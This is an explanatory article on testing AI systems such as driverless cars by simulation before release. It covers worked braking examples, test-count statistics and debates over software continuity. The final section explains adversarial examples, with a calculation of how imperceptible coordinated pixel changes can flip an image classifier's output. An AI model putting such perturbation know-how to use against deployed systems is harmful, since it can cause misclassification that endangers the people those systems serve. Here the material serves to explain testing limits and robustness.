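# Testing AI systems by simulation before release, and its limits when behaviour changes abruptly

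## What is tested, and what stands in for the real world

Simulation testing means running an AI system in an artificial setting to learn how it would behave in the real world. Developers of driverless cars, robots, weapons and language-model agents do much of their testing this way before release. Language-model agents are programs that carry out office work or write code by operating software tools. Simulation lets developers test a car's response to ten thousand pedestrians overnight without putting anyone at risk.

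Engineers simulated aircraft and bridges long before they had AI to test. They had equations for how air flows round a wing, so they could roughly predict what would happen in conditions between those they had tested. But a driverless car's software learns much of its behaviour from examples, and nobody can tell from its code how it will respond to an unfamiliar street. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) calls traditional comprehensive testing "no longer feasible" for many AI components, partly because so many things can vary.

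### One car and one pedestrian

An invented example can illustrate most of the vocabulary of simulation testing. A car is travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) when a pedestrian steps into the road 30 m ahead. The car's software takes 0.5 s to react, during which the car covers 7.5 m. The car then brakes at 7.5 m/s². Braking distance is the square of the speed divided by twice the deceleration, or 225 / 15 = 15 m, so the car stops after 22.5 m, 7.5 m short of the pedestrian.

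The *system under test* is the AI system the testers examine, along with the hardware and software it ships with. Here it is the whole car, including its cameras, driving software and brakes. A *configuration*, written x, is one complete setting of everything the test varies. If testers vary the speed, the pedestrian's distance and the height of the sun, "15 m/s, 30 m, 40°" is a configuration. Changing the software version also creates a new configuration.

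The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) points out that most current AI models are deterministic, meaning that the same input gives the same output. But the inputs vary because real sensors bring noise and dropped data, so two runs at the same speed and distance can end differently if the camera noise differs. Testers can include the noise in x, so that x is complete and each run is repeatable, or leave it out and accept that one x has a spread of results.

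The *margin* f(x) measures how far the system was from failing in configuration x. A margin of zero or less counts as a failure. For the braking car, the natural margin is the gap left in front of the pedestrian, so f(x) = 7.5 m. For a robot arm putting a cup on a shelf, the margin might be the distance from the cup to the shelf's edge. Recording only pass or fail would lose this information, because a car that stops 5 cm short of the pedestrian would pass just like one that stops 7.5 m short, even though such a narrow margin is a concern.

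Finally, the *operating domain* is the range of conditions in which the makers intend the system to work (the car industry calls it the "operational design domain"). For the braking car, it might be city streets in daylight at up to 15 m/s. A claim that the car is safe applies to this whole range, but the tests cover only some points in it.

### Why real trials run out

The obvious way to check such a claim is to drive. In *Driving to safety*, written for the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how much driving that would take. Deaths and injuries are rare per mile, which makes their rates hard to estimate.

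The simplest version of the calculation goes like this. American roads saw about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. If a car has a chance F of a fatal crash in each mile, it has a chance (1 − F)^n of covering n miles without one. A tester who wants 95% confidence that the car is no deadlier than human traffic needs that chance to be down to 5% when F equals the human rate:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − F) ≈ 3 / F ≈ 275 million miles

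A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years to drive those miles, and they would have to do it without a single death.

Measuring the death rate takes far more driving than setting an upper limit on it. An estimate accurate to within 20% requires about 96 deaths, by the standard formula (1.96 / 0.2)². At the human rate, 96 deaths take 8.8 billion miles, or four centuries for the same hundred cars. Kalra and Paddock put the full range of miles needed at hundreds of millions to hundreds of billions, and called driving them before release "an impossible proposition". At the time, according to Paddock in the trade publication GlobalSpec, no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles.

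That last figure is long out of date. In February 2026 Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, gave its total as nearly 200 million miles with no human driver. But Waymo drove most of those miles with paying passengers, after release, and it kept changing the software. The calculation assumes one fixed system, so strictly the mile count should restart from zero with each new version.

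In a December 2025 post to a system-safety mailing list, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, one of the people who later reworked the problem calls the original framing unrealistic because it considers only the car's accident-free mileage. They point out that nobody would put a vehicle on the road without already having good reason to trust it. The better question is how much the driving adds to that trust. Even then, strong safety claims remain hard to prove, and a tester's final confidence depends heavily on their initial confidence. Much of that initial confidence has to come from somewhere other than the road, and simulation is one of the few possible sources.

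Mileage is only part of the difficulty, because a test fleet meets the same conditions, such as a dry afternoon, thousands of times. The Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, argues in *Test and Evaluation* (2024) that testers need digital tools when there are more combinations of conditions than their schedule, money and equipment allow them to test physically. For example, ten conditions with five settings each make 5^10 combinations, nearly 9.8 million. At ten minutes a trial, one test track running without a break would need about 186 years to test them all. Simulating even a few thousand well-chosen combinations covers cases that a physical programme would never reach.

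The Defense Science Board adds cases that testers cannot stage physically. They may have no adequate copy of an adversary's equipment, or a force may not want to reveal in the open what its aircraft can do. The board's preferred example is the Joint Simulation Environment for the F-35 fighter, which provides a virtual range because physical ranges are no longer enough for testing such connected weapon systems. Physical trials then check the requirements under a sample of conditions, and the board expects that sample to become an ever smaller part of the evidence as systems grow more complex.

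It's a strong argument for simulating more, but a weak one for relying on simulation alone, which the board doesn't propose. Under existing US law, an assessment based exclusively on computer modelling or simulation doesn't count as an operational test, meaning a field test under realistic conditions. Simulation isn't always cheaper, either. When the Navy wanted to know how the aircraft carrier *Gerald R. Ford* would withstand underwater shock, a simulation-based assessment was projected to cost about three times as much as the physical trial, and the Navy ran the trial.

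The Defense Science Board's *Digital Engineering Capability to Automate Testing and Evaluation* (2024) lists circumstances in which real-world testing is still necessary. One is when engineers do not understand a system's complexities and interdependencies well enough, as with human behaviour and autonomous systems. Autonomous systems are therefore among those for which the board trusts simulation least, even though the wide range of cases they face makes simulation especially necessary.

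### Four things that go by similar names

Engineers use "simulator", "virtual environment", "surrogate model" and "digital twin" loosely, sometimes for the same thing, but the four differ in what runs during a test.

A *simulator* is a program that computes, step by step, how the world would respond to the system being tested. When driving software sends a command to brake, for example, the simulator calculates how fast the car slows, where it is a tenth of a second later and what its cameras would then show. The test runs the system's actual software, if not the whole system, in this simulated world.

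The *virtual environment* is the setting in which the system acts, such as a street with parked cars and a pedestrian. One simulator can host thousands of environments, much as one game engine can host many games. The distinction matters most for language-model agents, whose environment may be a mock office with tools and users but no physics to compute. It matters less for cars, where the simulator and environment usually come together.

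A *surrogate model* predicts test results from earlier simulations, without running the system under test again. An engineer simulates the braking car at forty combinations of speed and distance, records the margins and fits a statistical curve to them. The curve then predicts the margin almost at once for a speed and distance that nobody has simulated. This takes little compute because the curve doesn't simulate the street or cameras or run the driving software. For the same reason, the prediction can be no better than the forty results and the curve's assumptions about what lies between them.

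A *digital twin* is a virtual copy of one particular object, kept up to date with sensor readings and maintenance records. The Defense Science Board gives the example of an item with its own serial number. An ordinary simulator of the braking car assumes factory brakes, which can slow it at 7.5 m/s². Suppose one car in the fleet has worn pads and manages only 6.8 m/s². Its twin would use that lower figure and compute a margin of about 6 m instead of 7.5 m. A twin can also become out of date. If a garage replaces the pads and nobody updates the record, the twin will still compute the margin for worn pads.

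A twin can also replace the car in a simulator. The board describes a carmaker that keeps a twin of every car it sells, and can drive a hundred twins for a day to get the information that a hundred drivers in physical cars would produce in a month. The board notes that this requires "enough computing power", which is a substantial condition.

The word "model" can be confusing here because it has two meanings. In "modelling and simulation" it means a description of some part of the world, such as a set of equations for tyre grip. In machine learning it means the trained program, which is often what is being tested. A single test can involve both kinds of model, and the Department of Defense guidebook warns readers about the ambiguity.

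### Replaying the world, or letting it react

Suppose a car's cameras recorded a human driver who met the pedestrian at 30 m, braked and stopped 7.5 m short. A developer can feed that recording to new driving software and log the software's decisions. This is called *open-loop* testing because the decisions don't change what happens in the recording.

Open-loop replay is inexpensive and uses real images. It suits questions about perception, such as whether the software finds the pedestrian in every frame and how soon. It cannot show whether the car would have stopped, because software that never braked would still receive the same images of a car slowing down, with the pedestrian still 7.5 m ahead at the end. A tester can infer a crash from the missing brake command, but replay doesn't show how the consequences of subtler mistakes build up, such as a slight drift in the lane that puts the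 car at a worse angle for the next bend.

In *closed-loop* simulation, the software's decisions affect what it sees next. The simulator produces a camera picture, the software responds with steering and braking, and the simulator moves the car and everything else before producing the next picture from the car's new position. At ten steps a second, this loop repeats about 25 times before the braking car stops. If the software brakes late, the pedestrian appears larger in the next picture, and the software has to deal with the situation it has created.

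Some simulators move the car under test according to its own decisions but keep other road users on their recorded paths. This works as long as the car behaves roughly as the recorded driver did. If it brakes harder, the van behind keeps moving as recorded and hits it, and the simulator reports a collision that a real van driver might have avoided. To prevent this, developers have to program or train the other road users to react, and the test result then depends on how well they imitate real ones.

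### The kinds of simulator

Recorded logs are at one end of the range. Their great advantage is that everything in them happened, but they don't include variations on those events, such as the same pedestrian stepping out half a second later.

Physics engines and game engines are at the other end. Someone builds the street from shapes and surfaces, and the program computes motion, light and contact from equations. CARLA, a free driving simulator, runs on the Unreal game engine. Many robotics laboratories use MuJoCo, a physics engine that computes how joints move and how hard a gripper presses on an object. The tester has complete control, and can set the height of the sun by typing in a number or repeat a run exactly. The drawback is that the simulated world contains only what somebody thought to build. For example, a simulated camera won't show how light scatters inside a dirty lens unless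 somebody has modelled it.

In *hardware in the loop* testing, engineers connect part of the real machine, such as the car's computer or brake unit, to a simulator that supplies the electrical signals it would get on the road. This catches faults that software-only simulation misses, such as a processor that takes too long when the street is crowded. But real hardware runs in real time, so an hour of simulated driving takes an hour, and the test loses the great speed advantage of pure software. The Defense Science Board describes how a simulation of electronic warfare might develop in this direction over a programme's life. It might start as a rough model containing none of the system's real software, become a software emulator, and end up as a physical device that emits exact radio waveforms in a live test.

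Armed forces also classify tests by whether the people and equipment are real or simulated. In a *live* test, real people operate real equipment. In a *virtual* test, real people operate simulated equipment, as pilots do in a flight simulator. In a *constructive* test, the people are simulated too. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends combining all three with extensive simulation, and lists as one difficulty that opaque components have "unknown performance in untested scenarios".

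Scenes reconstructed by neural networks are meant to combine the realism of a log with the freedom of a game engine. Developers fit a network to recordings of a real street until it can render that street from viewpoints the cameras never occupied. The car can then leave the recorded path and still receive realistic pictures, which makes closed-loop testing possible on real footage. The pictures get worse the further the car strays from that path. The lighting, including the position of the sun, also tends to stay as it was during the recording unless the developers separate it from the scene.

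The newest kind of simulation uses a *world model*, a neural network that has learned, largely from video, to predict what the sensors will show next given what the system does now. It generates the world as it runs, so it isn't tied to a particular street. Waymo announced its World Model in February 2026, building it on Genie 3, a general-purpose world model from Google DeepMind. Waymo's model produces camera images and matching lidar data (distance measurements by laser), and engineers can steer it by changing the car's actions, the road layout or a written description. Waymo's examples included a tornado and an elephant in the road, which are too rare to wait for its fleet to record.

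Google DeepMind did something similar for robots in December 2025. It tested versions of a two-armed robot's control software without moving any real arms, using its video generator Veo to produce what the robot's cameras would see in response to the software's commands. The researchers could edit the opening picture to put unfamiliar objects on the table. They also ran the same software on real robots and reported that the generated trials predicted which versions would do better.

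A world model learns regularities from video instead of being programmed with the laws of motion, so it may render a braking car realistically but get the stopping distance wrong by two metres. A game engine has the opposite weakness, since it simulates the braking correctly in a street that looks artificial. Whether either error matters depends on the use. Showing that a simulation is close enough for a stated use is a separate task, called validation.

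### A failure between two tests

In a version of the braking car example with a perfect simulator, the testers vary only the height of the sun above the horizon. At most heights the car stops with 7.5 m to spare, as before.

Between 12.3° and 12.7°, however, the sun causes a flare over the part of the camera image that shows the pedestrian. The tracker, the software that follows each person from frame to frame, loses the pedestrian for a further 0.6 s. The car covers another 9 m before it brakes, so it needs 31.5 m to stop but has only 30 m. It has braked for only 13.5 m when it reaches the pedestrian, so it is still moving at √(225 − 2 × 7.5 × 13.5) = √22.5, or about 4.7 m/s (17 km/h), which is enough to knock a person down.

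| Height of the sun | Time before braking | Stopping distance | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12° | 0.5 s | 22.5 m | 7.5 m |
| 12.5° | 1.1 s | 31.5 m | −1.5 m |
| 13° | 0.5 s | 22.5 m | 7.5 m |

The testers run the simulation at every whole degree, and every test passes with the same margin, 7.5 m. Because the margin doesn't dip at 12° or 13°, nobody has a reason to look more closely. Road trials would probably miss the problem too. On a spring morning at middle latitudes, the sun crosses the bad band in two or three minutes, and a pedestrian would have to step out at the right distance during that time. With a large enough fleet and enough mornings, this will happen.

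The simulator made no mistake here. Had anyone typed in 12.5°, it would have computed the collision correctly.

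## From tested cases to untested ones

Testers who run the braking car at every whole degree of sun height, from the horizon to overhead, get 91 results. If they then call the car safe in daylight, their mistake is to infer from those results that it is safe at the infinitely many heights they didn't test.

### The argument from nearby tests

Written out in full, the step looks like this:

1. The system passed every test with a margin of at least m.
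2. Every untested configuration in the operating domain lies within a distance r of a tested one.
3. The margin changes by at most L for each unit of distance.
4. So the margin in an untested configuration is at least m − Lr, and the system passes everywhere if Lr is smaller than m.

The logic is valid, and testers can check most of what goes into it, because they recorded the margins and chose where to put the tests. The limit on change, L, is harder to check. Mathematicians call it a *Lipschitz constant*, and it must hold for every pair of configurations, including pairs that nobody has run. Tests can show that a proposed L is too low. If two configurations 0.1 apart have margins that differ by 3, L must be at least 30. But tests alone can't show that a proposed L is high enough, because the margin could always change more steeply somewhere between two tested configurations.

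For the braking car's speed, we can calculate L from physics. At a speed of s metres per second, the margin is 30 − 0.5s − s²/15 metres. One extra metre per second therefore reduces the margin by half a metre of reaction distance plus about 2s/15 metres of braking distance. The reduction is largest at the top speed of 15 m/s, where it is 2.5 m, so L is 2.5 metres per m/s.

Suppose the testers run one test, at 7.5 m/s. The car stops after 7.5 m, leaving a margin of 22.5 m. Every speed in the operating domain is within 7.5 m/s of the tested one, so the margin can't be more than 2.5 × 7.5 = 18.75 m lower anywhere. The car must therefore stop with at least 3.75 m to spare at every speed up to 15 m/s. The true minimum is 7.5 m, so the guarantee is pessimistic but correct. One test covers infinitely many speeds, provided that the software reacts in 0.5 s at all of them.

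The same reasoning fails for the height of the sun. The equal margins at 12° and 13° suggest that L is close to zero, but the margin drops by 9 m at the edge of the flare band. If the tracker loses the pedestrian at exactly 12.3°, the whole drop happens at that angle and no value of L is large enough.

Suppose instead that the flare builds up over a hundredth of a degree. The margin is then continuous, meaning that it never jumps, but L is at least 900 metres per degree. With a margin of 7.5 m, each test covers only 7.5 / 900 = 0.0083° on either side. The testers would need a test about every sixtieth of a degree, or 5,400 between the horizon and overhead. A simulator could run those in an afternoon, and about two dozen would land in the bad band and expose the fault. But the testers would order that many only if they knew how steeply the margin can change, which they can't work out from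 continuity alone.

### How many tests it takes

The sun's height is only one input. To see what happens with several, scale each of d inputs to run from 0 to 1, so that the operating domain is a cube with sides of length 1. Measure the distance between two configurations as the largest change in any single input. A test that passes with margin m then covers everything within m/L of it in each input, which is a small cube with sides of 2m/L. About L/2m of these fit along each edge of the domain, so filling the domain takes about

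N ≈ (L / 2m)^d

tests. The formula is approximate because the number along each edge has to be rounded up, and because a configuration exactly m/L from a test could have a margin of zero, which counts as a failure. With m = 0.5 the count is simply L^d:

| Inputs varied (d) | Tests if L = 10 | Tests if L = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,000 | 1 million |
| 6 | 1 million | 1 trillion |
| 10 | 10 billion | 10^20 |

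At one test a second, the thousand tests in the top row take 17 minutes. Ten billion tests would take 317 years on one computer, or about four months on a thousand computers. A million computers, each running a thousand tests a second, would need more than 3,000 years to run 10^20 tests.

Ten inputs is few even for the braking car, which would need that many to cover the following: its speed; the pedestrian's distance, walking speed, height and clothing; the sun; rain; road grip; oncoming headlights; and dirt on the lens. The number of tests also depends on how the distance between inputs is measured. In a straight line, the corners of each small cube are further from the test than its faces are. For the same L, a grid like this one would then need √d times as many tests along each edge, or 100,000 times as many in total when d is 10.

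The exponent can also help testers. With ten inputs, halving L or doubling m divides the count by 2^10, or 1,024. Proving that the margin changes half as fast as feared therefore helps as much as a thousandfold increase in computing power. In the table, dropping an input shown not to affect the margin divides the count by 10 or 100. All of these reductions come from knowing something about the system beyond its test results.

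### Is software continuous?

Engineers who test bridges and wings rarely state that they are assuming a limit on change, because physics usually provides one. The computer scientist David Parnas argued that software engineers can't rely on such a limit. In 1985 he resigned from a panel advising on the computing for the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's planned shield against nuclear missiles. *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985) gives his reasons for thinking that nobody could ever trust the shield's software.

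Parnas compared software with older kinds of engineering. He wrote that a system described by continuous functions can contain "no hidden surprises", because small changes in its inputs always cause small changes in its outputs. Early switching equipment didn't have this property, but it had so few possible states that engineers could test them all. Computer hardware has an enormous number of states, but it consists largely of copies of small circuits, which engineers can test exhaustively. Software's functions aren't continuous, it has too many states to test one by one, and it contains little repetition. Parnas thought this difference was fundamental and that better technology wouldn't remove it.

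His phrase "correspondingly small" requires more than continuity, since a continuous margin can still fall by 900 metres per degree. His argument requires a modest L, which bridge engineers usually have.

Parnas also described hybrid systems, in which engineers identify a few separate operating states and apply continuous mathematics within each. The braking car in the example is a hybrid system. Its margin varies smoothly while the tracker follows the pedestrian, and also while the flare hides them, though at a lower level. Testers could manage with very few tests if they knew about both states and where the car passes from one to the other, but they don't know that the second state exists.

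*Evaluation of safety-critical software* (Parnas, van Schouwen and Kwan, 1990) counted methods for testing the trustworthiness of software "among the most controversial issues" of the time. In *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007), a committee of the US National Research Council drew the same contrast as Parnas. It wrote that engineers can infer a great deal about a physical product from a few sample points because physical phenomena are continuous, whereas limited testing of software can rarely provide compelling evidence about all conditions. The committee wanted developers to show explicitly how their tests supported each claim, and to fill the remaining gap with analysis.

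Jackson (2009) built on the committee's study in *A Direct Path to Dependable Software*. He wrote more bluntly that software is not continuous, so a successful test "says nothing about the system's response to a similar but distinct input."

A passed test can tell programmers something about similar inputs. If it couldn't, most everyday testing would be worthless, yet a great deal of lightly tested software works. *Proving Programs Continuous*, a commentary in the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM*, offers an explanation. If a program computes the correct square root of 10, 100 and 1,000, a tester will expect it to handle the numbers in between. The program could behave entirely differently there, but programmers prefer rules that are easy to understand, and so they "naturally strive toward continuity". The explanation is plausible, but the commentary includes no measurements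 to support it. It also assumes that a programmer wrote the rule, so it gives testers no reason to expect the same of a trained neural network.

The commentary introduced a more direct reply to Parnas, *Continuity and Robustness of Programs*, in which Chaudhuri, Gulwani and Lublinerman (2012) proved that some common programs are continuous after all. They traced most discontinuities to branches, which are instructions of the form "if this condition holds, do A, otherwise do B". A tiny change in input can make the program do B instead of A, but this does not break continuity if A and B give the same result at the point where the condition flips.

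Every standard sorting program, for example, has many branches, but its output changes gradually with its input. If each number in the list changes by at most 1, the number in each position of the sorted list also changes by at most 1, so L is 1. The length of the shortest route through a road network also changes gradually. If the network has N roads and each changes in length by at most a metre, the shortest distance changes by at most N metres.

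Choosing the most valuable load that a van can carry is different, because a tiny change in weight can sharply change the value of the best load. Suppose the van can take 100 kg, and the goods are one crate of exactly 100 kg worth £1,000 and another of 50 kg worth £200. The best load is worth £1,000. If the heavy crate gains a gram, it no longer fits, and the best load is worth £200. Chaudhuri and colleagues showed that this problem is discontinuous in the items' weights and in the total weight allowed, though a small change in the items' values causes only a proportionate change in the result.

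*Proving Programs Robust* (Chaudhuri, Gulwani and colleagues, 2011) describes a method that checks each path of a branch for continuity, then checks that the paths agree wherever a small change could flip the condition. For programs that pass, a further step computes the limit L, which may depend on the size of the input, such as the number of roads, but not on its values. The braking car would rightly fail the check, because at 12.3° one path leads to a margin of 7.5 m and the other to −1.5 m.

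Whether behaviour changes abruptly depends on which output the analyst examines. If one road gets a metre longer, the length of the shortest route changes by at most a metre, but the route itself can switch to entirely different roads. Similarly, a car might pass to the left of a fallen branch from one position and to the right from another a centimetre away. Its steering changes abruptly, but its margin doesn't if both sides are equally clear. The argument from nearby tests requires only that the margin changes slowly, so abrupt changes in the software's decisions don't automatically invalidate it.

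Chaudhuri and colleagues wrote that complete software systems are rarely continuous, and that many realistic programs have a usable L only in some regions of their inputs. Their proofs apply to code with explicit branches and loops, while proofs for neural networks use other techniques.

In *Continuity in Software Systems* (2002), Dick Hamlet, a researcher in the theory of software testing, explored what continuity could mean for programs and how testers might use it, but he doubted that its absence was to blame for unreliable software. Many tasks are discontinuous by nature, and software is useful partly because it can handle them. For example, a car approaching a traffic light should behave very differently when amber turns to red, and smoothing its response would make it worse. On this view, testers should worry about jumps that the task doesn't call for, so someone must first work out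 where the task does call for them.

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, an undated web page, applies Parnas's reasoning to machine learning. It says engineers can comprehensively test a system with very many states only when they can describe its performance envelope, roughly the limits within which it performs as intended. They can then interpolate between test points and extrapolate beyond them. According to the page, this is difficult for machine-learning systems because no underlying theory describes them and they "often exhibit chaotic changes in response to small input variations".

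The officials give no figures for "often". They propose remedies that include more modelling and simulation, and continued testing after the armed forces begin using a system. More simulation reduces the distance between tests, but simulation alone cannot establish L.

### Random tests and failure rates

Testers can also do without L by choosing tests at random, but the choice must match the *operational profile*, which is how likely each configuration is in real use. For example, if 2% of journeys take place in fog, each test should have a 2% chance of being foggy.

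The *failure region* is the set of configurations in which the system fails. Let v be its total probability under the operational profile, so that v is the chance that a randomly drawn configuration produces a failure. As in Kalra and Paddock's calculation for road miles, the chance that N independent draws all miss the region is

(1 − v)^N

Here v is the probability that a random test lands in the failure region. When v is 0.01, a hundred tests all miss the region 37% of the time, and three hundred all miss it 5% of the time. When v is 0.000001, three hundred tests all miss it 99.97% of the time and a million all miss it 37% of the time. It takes about three million to reduce that to 5%. As a rule of thumb, a tester who has run N random tests without a failure can be 95% confident that v is below 3/N.

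The formula doesn't include the number of inputs or the shape of the failure region, so ten thousand inputs are no worse than ten, and the region may be one solid block or a million thin slivers. For the braking car, suppose every sun height from 0° to 90° is equally likely. The bad band is 0.4° wide, so v is 0.4 / 90, or about 0.44%. Testers who drew 91 heights at random would have a one in three chance of hitting the band, whereas the 91 whole degrees had no chance. With 673 random heights, the chance would be 95%.

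Three hundred passes in random tests suggest that the car fails less than 1% of the time, but they can't show that it is safe in any particular case, such as at 12.5°. The remaining failures might all involve children, or all happen at a single junction. Even a low failure rate can be unacceptable in heavy use. If a fleet meets 10,000 pedestrians a day and hits one in a million, it will have a collision about every hundred days.

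The result also depends on the accuracy of the profile. Suppose the testers assume that 1% of journeys take place in low sun, but the true figure is 10% because many customers commute eastward at dawn. Failures caused by glare will be ten times as common as estimated. Like an error in L, an error in the profile doesn't show up in the test results.

Finding faults raises the number of failure-free tests needed to support a claim of reliability. Jackson says it takes about 5,000 tests without a failure to claim, with 99% confidence, that at most one input in a thousand will fail (the formula gives about 4,600). If testing has revealed ten bugs, he puts the requirement nearer 20,000 subsequent tests without a failure. He regards each bug found as evidence that there are more to find, whereas many programmers feel reassured when they have found and fixed one.

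### The limits at very low failure rates

Aircraft controls need failure rates far below one in a thousand. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli worked out how long it would take to demonstrate such rates by testing. Their example was a flight computer allowed one failure in a billion ten-hour missions.

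They first had to explain why a program should have a failure rate at all, since it doesn't wear out and always contains the same faults. They attributed the randomness to the program's surroundings, which feed it an unpredictable sequence of inputs, some of which trigger a fault. If each input triggers a failure with probability p, and the program receives K inputs an hour, the chance of at least one failure in t hours is 1 − (1 − p)^(Kt). At ten inputs a second, p must be no more than 2.8 × 10^-15 to meet the target.

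A computer that just meets the target fails on average once in about 10^10 hours. Testers running one copy would expect to wait 1.14 million years for the first failure, or 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies. A single failure would still give only a very rough estimate of the rate. Butler and Finelli added that such equipment is so expensive that testers can rarely run more than ten copies.

They also considered whether developers could extrapolate instead. A program fails less often as programmers find and remove its bugs, and a *reliability growth model* fits a curve to this improvement to predict later failure rates. In one program from an earlier experiment, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over six bug fixes. According to the extended curve, reaching the flight computer's target would require removing 23 bugs. Finding the 23rd would take an expected 340,000 years,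 even if the curve remained accurate that far.

A simulator that runs a thousand times faster than real time, on a thousand machines, would get through 10^10 hours of flight in about fourteen months. But it would measure the failure rate in the simulator, under the profile its programmers gave it. That rate applies to real flights only if the programmers correctly modelled the kind of event that happens once in ten billion hours. Someone or something must also judge whether each result is correct, which Butler and Finelli thought often takes longer than running the program. Faster ways to estimate rare failures can reduce the number of runs, but the estimate still depends on the profile.

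Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar limit by another route, in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). They asked how confident a person should become after watching a system run without failing. Suppose the observer starts with no idea of the failure rate λ and treats all values as equally plausible. After T hours without a failure, each value's plausibility is proportional to e^(−λT), so high rates have become unlikely. At a given rate, the chance of surviving a further t hours is e^(−λt). Averaged over the rates that remain plausible, this comes to

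T / (T + t)

A period without failure justifies only even odds that the next period of the same length will also be free of failure, and 99% confidence in one failure-free year requires 99 years without failure. A stronger claim requires good prior reasons to believe that the failure rate is low, such as the way the developers built the system or a mathematical analysis of it.

Less demanding targets require a manageable amount of testing. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, lists how much failure-free operation is needed for each of its four safety levels. For 99% confidence at the strictest level, equipment that runs continuously needs 4.6 billion hours. Equipment that acts only on demand, such as an emergency shutdown system, needs 460,000 demands, which a simulator could supply.

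### Do such statistics apply to software?

Some engineers reject the whole approach. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, object to the assumption that a program has the same chance of success each time it runs. Parts wear out at roughly predictable rates, but a program fails because of a mistake that was there from the beginning. Safety standards also differ on this. IEC 61508 recommends probabilistic testing, while DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, does not allow safety assessors to assign software a failure rate as they would for hardware.

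Daniels and Tudor report that Peter Ladkin and Littlewood defended the statistics in 2016. Ladkin and Littlewood agreed that a program which fails in certain circumstances will fail every time those exact circumstances recur, but argued that failures in use are still random because nobody knows when such an input will arrive. Butler and Finelli reason the same way.

Daniels and Tudor reply with examples. A program that mishandles 29 February could start running on 1 March 2016, work perfectly for 35,040 hours, and fail the next day. A program with a counter that overflows after 65,535 runs will succeed 65,535 times in a row and then fail. Running a million copies for an hour each gives a million hours of operation, but no assurance that any copy will last for two hours.

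In each example the tests weren't a random sample of the conditions of use. The dates tested, for instance, covered four consecutive years that stopped just short of a leap day. If the testers had drawn the date at random for each test, each would have had a 1 in 1,461 chance of landing on 29 February, and about 4,400 tests would have given them a 95% chance of catching the bug. They could also have started the counter at a random value. Randomising conditions like these is easy in a simulator and nearly impossible in the field, so the examples are stronger evidence against relying on service records than against relying on simulation.

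But the testers would have had to think of including the date and the counter. Daniels and Tudor point out that it is very difficult to identify everything in a program's environment that it depends on, and this part of their argument still holds. It applies especially to a system that keeps a memory of earlier events, because its behaviour may depend on everything that has happened since it was switched on.

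The profile can also change after testing. Daniels and Tudor cite the Ariane 5 rocket, whose makers reused guidance software that had worked on Ariane 4. The new rocket flew a different path, and the software failed.

In war, an opponent can change the profile on purpose. If the braking car were a military vehicle, an enemy who learned about the flare would attack when the sun stood at 12.5°. A failure region with a probability of 0.44% in testing could then account for most of the vehicle's encounters with the enemy. Parnas had raised the same problem with missile defence, where the attacker could change the characteristics of weapons and decoys on the day of battle.

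## How the behaviour of AI systems can change abruptly

Suppose a tester has only two results for the braking car. It stops 7.5 m short of the pedestrian when the sun is at 12°, and hits them when the sun is at 12.5°. These results don't show why the outcomes differ. The margin may have jumped, fallen steeply, or dipped into a narrow failure region with safe sun heights on both sides. A tiny early difference may have grown during the run. Or the car may fail occasionally at every sun height, and happened to fail at 12.5°. If the tester had changed a written instruction instead of the sun's height, it would also be unclear how large the change was. A remedy for one of these six cases can be useless for another.

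### Jumps

In a *true jump*, the margin goes from one value to another without taking any value in between. The usual cause is a step in the software that turns a continuous score into a choice. Suppose the car's network scores each object between 0 and 1 for being a pedestrian, and the software brakes when the score is above 0.5. The car stops with room to spare if the score stays at 0.501, but drives on if it stays at 0.499.

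An AI system's output can also change abruptly when the system chooses the highest-scoring of several labels. If "pedestrian" scores 0.41 and "road sign" scores 0.40, a fall of 0.02 in the first score changes the label from "pedestrian" to "road sign". Abrupt changes can also occur in the plans that driving software makes. *Beyond Planning* (2026) reports that systems trained to plan a path directly from camera images produce plans with "discrete speed jumps", although the controllers that carry out those plans are designed for smooth ones.

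*CNS-Bench* (Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues, 2025) found what may be abrupt changes in the behaviour of image classifiers, which name the main object in a picture. The study used an image generator to alter pictures gradually, for example by adding snow or by turning a photograph into a cartoon. It measured each picture's *failure point*, the smallest amount of change at which the classifier gives the wrong label. The failure points for snow were spread over the whole scale, but most of those for cartoon style were near 1.5. This may be because "comic book" is one of the available labels, and the classifier chooses it over the correct one once a picture looks enough like a cartoon.

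### Slopes too steep to test

The margin can also be continuous but change so fast that no practical set of tests can be spaced closely enough. Neural networks often behave like this. A typical image network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up and passes the sums through simple functions, layer after layer. Each of these operations is continuous, so the final scores are continuous too, and a finite limit L exists.

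If each of a system's fifty layers can enlarge the difference between two inputs by at most 1.5 times, then L, the most the whole system can enlarge it, is at most 1.5^50, or about 640 million. This limit is correct, but no tester could run enough tests to make use of it. The true L is normally much lower, but tests alone can't establish it.

The number of inputs adds to the problem. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers. Take the simplest possible network, a single weighted sum in which every weight is 0.01 or −0.01, and let each number run from 0 to 1 in 255 steps. Now change every number by one step, which nobody would notice, going up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative. Each change moves the score by only 0.01 / 255, but all of them push it the same way:

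150,528 × 0.01 / 255 ≈ 5.9

If the network converts its score to a probability with the usual logistic function, a rise of 5.9 in the score takes the probability from 50% to 99.7%. If a tester instead tossed a coin to decide whether to raise or lower each number, most of the changes would cancel out, and the score would typically move by √150,528 × 0.01 / 255, or about 0.015. Testing this network with random noise would therefore underestimate its worst-case change in score by a factor of nearly 400.

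Researchers call pictures deliberately altered in this way *adversarial examples*. In 2014 Szegedy and colleagues, cited in the Department of Defense guidebook, showed that changes too small for people to see could make image networks give wrong labels. Developers have since made networks harder to fool by training them on such pictures, but this hasn't removed the weakness.

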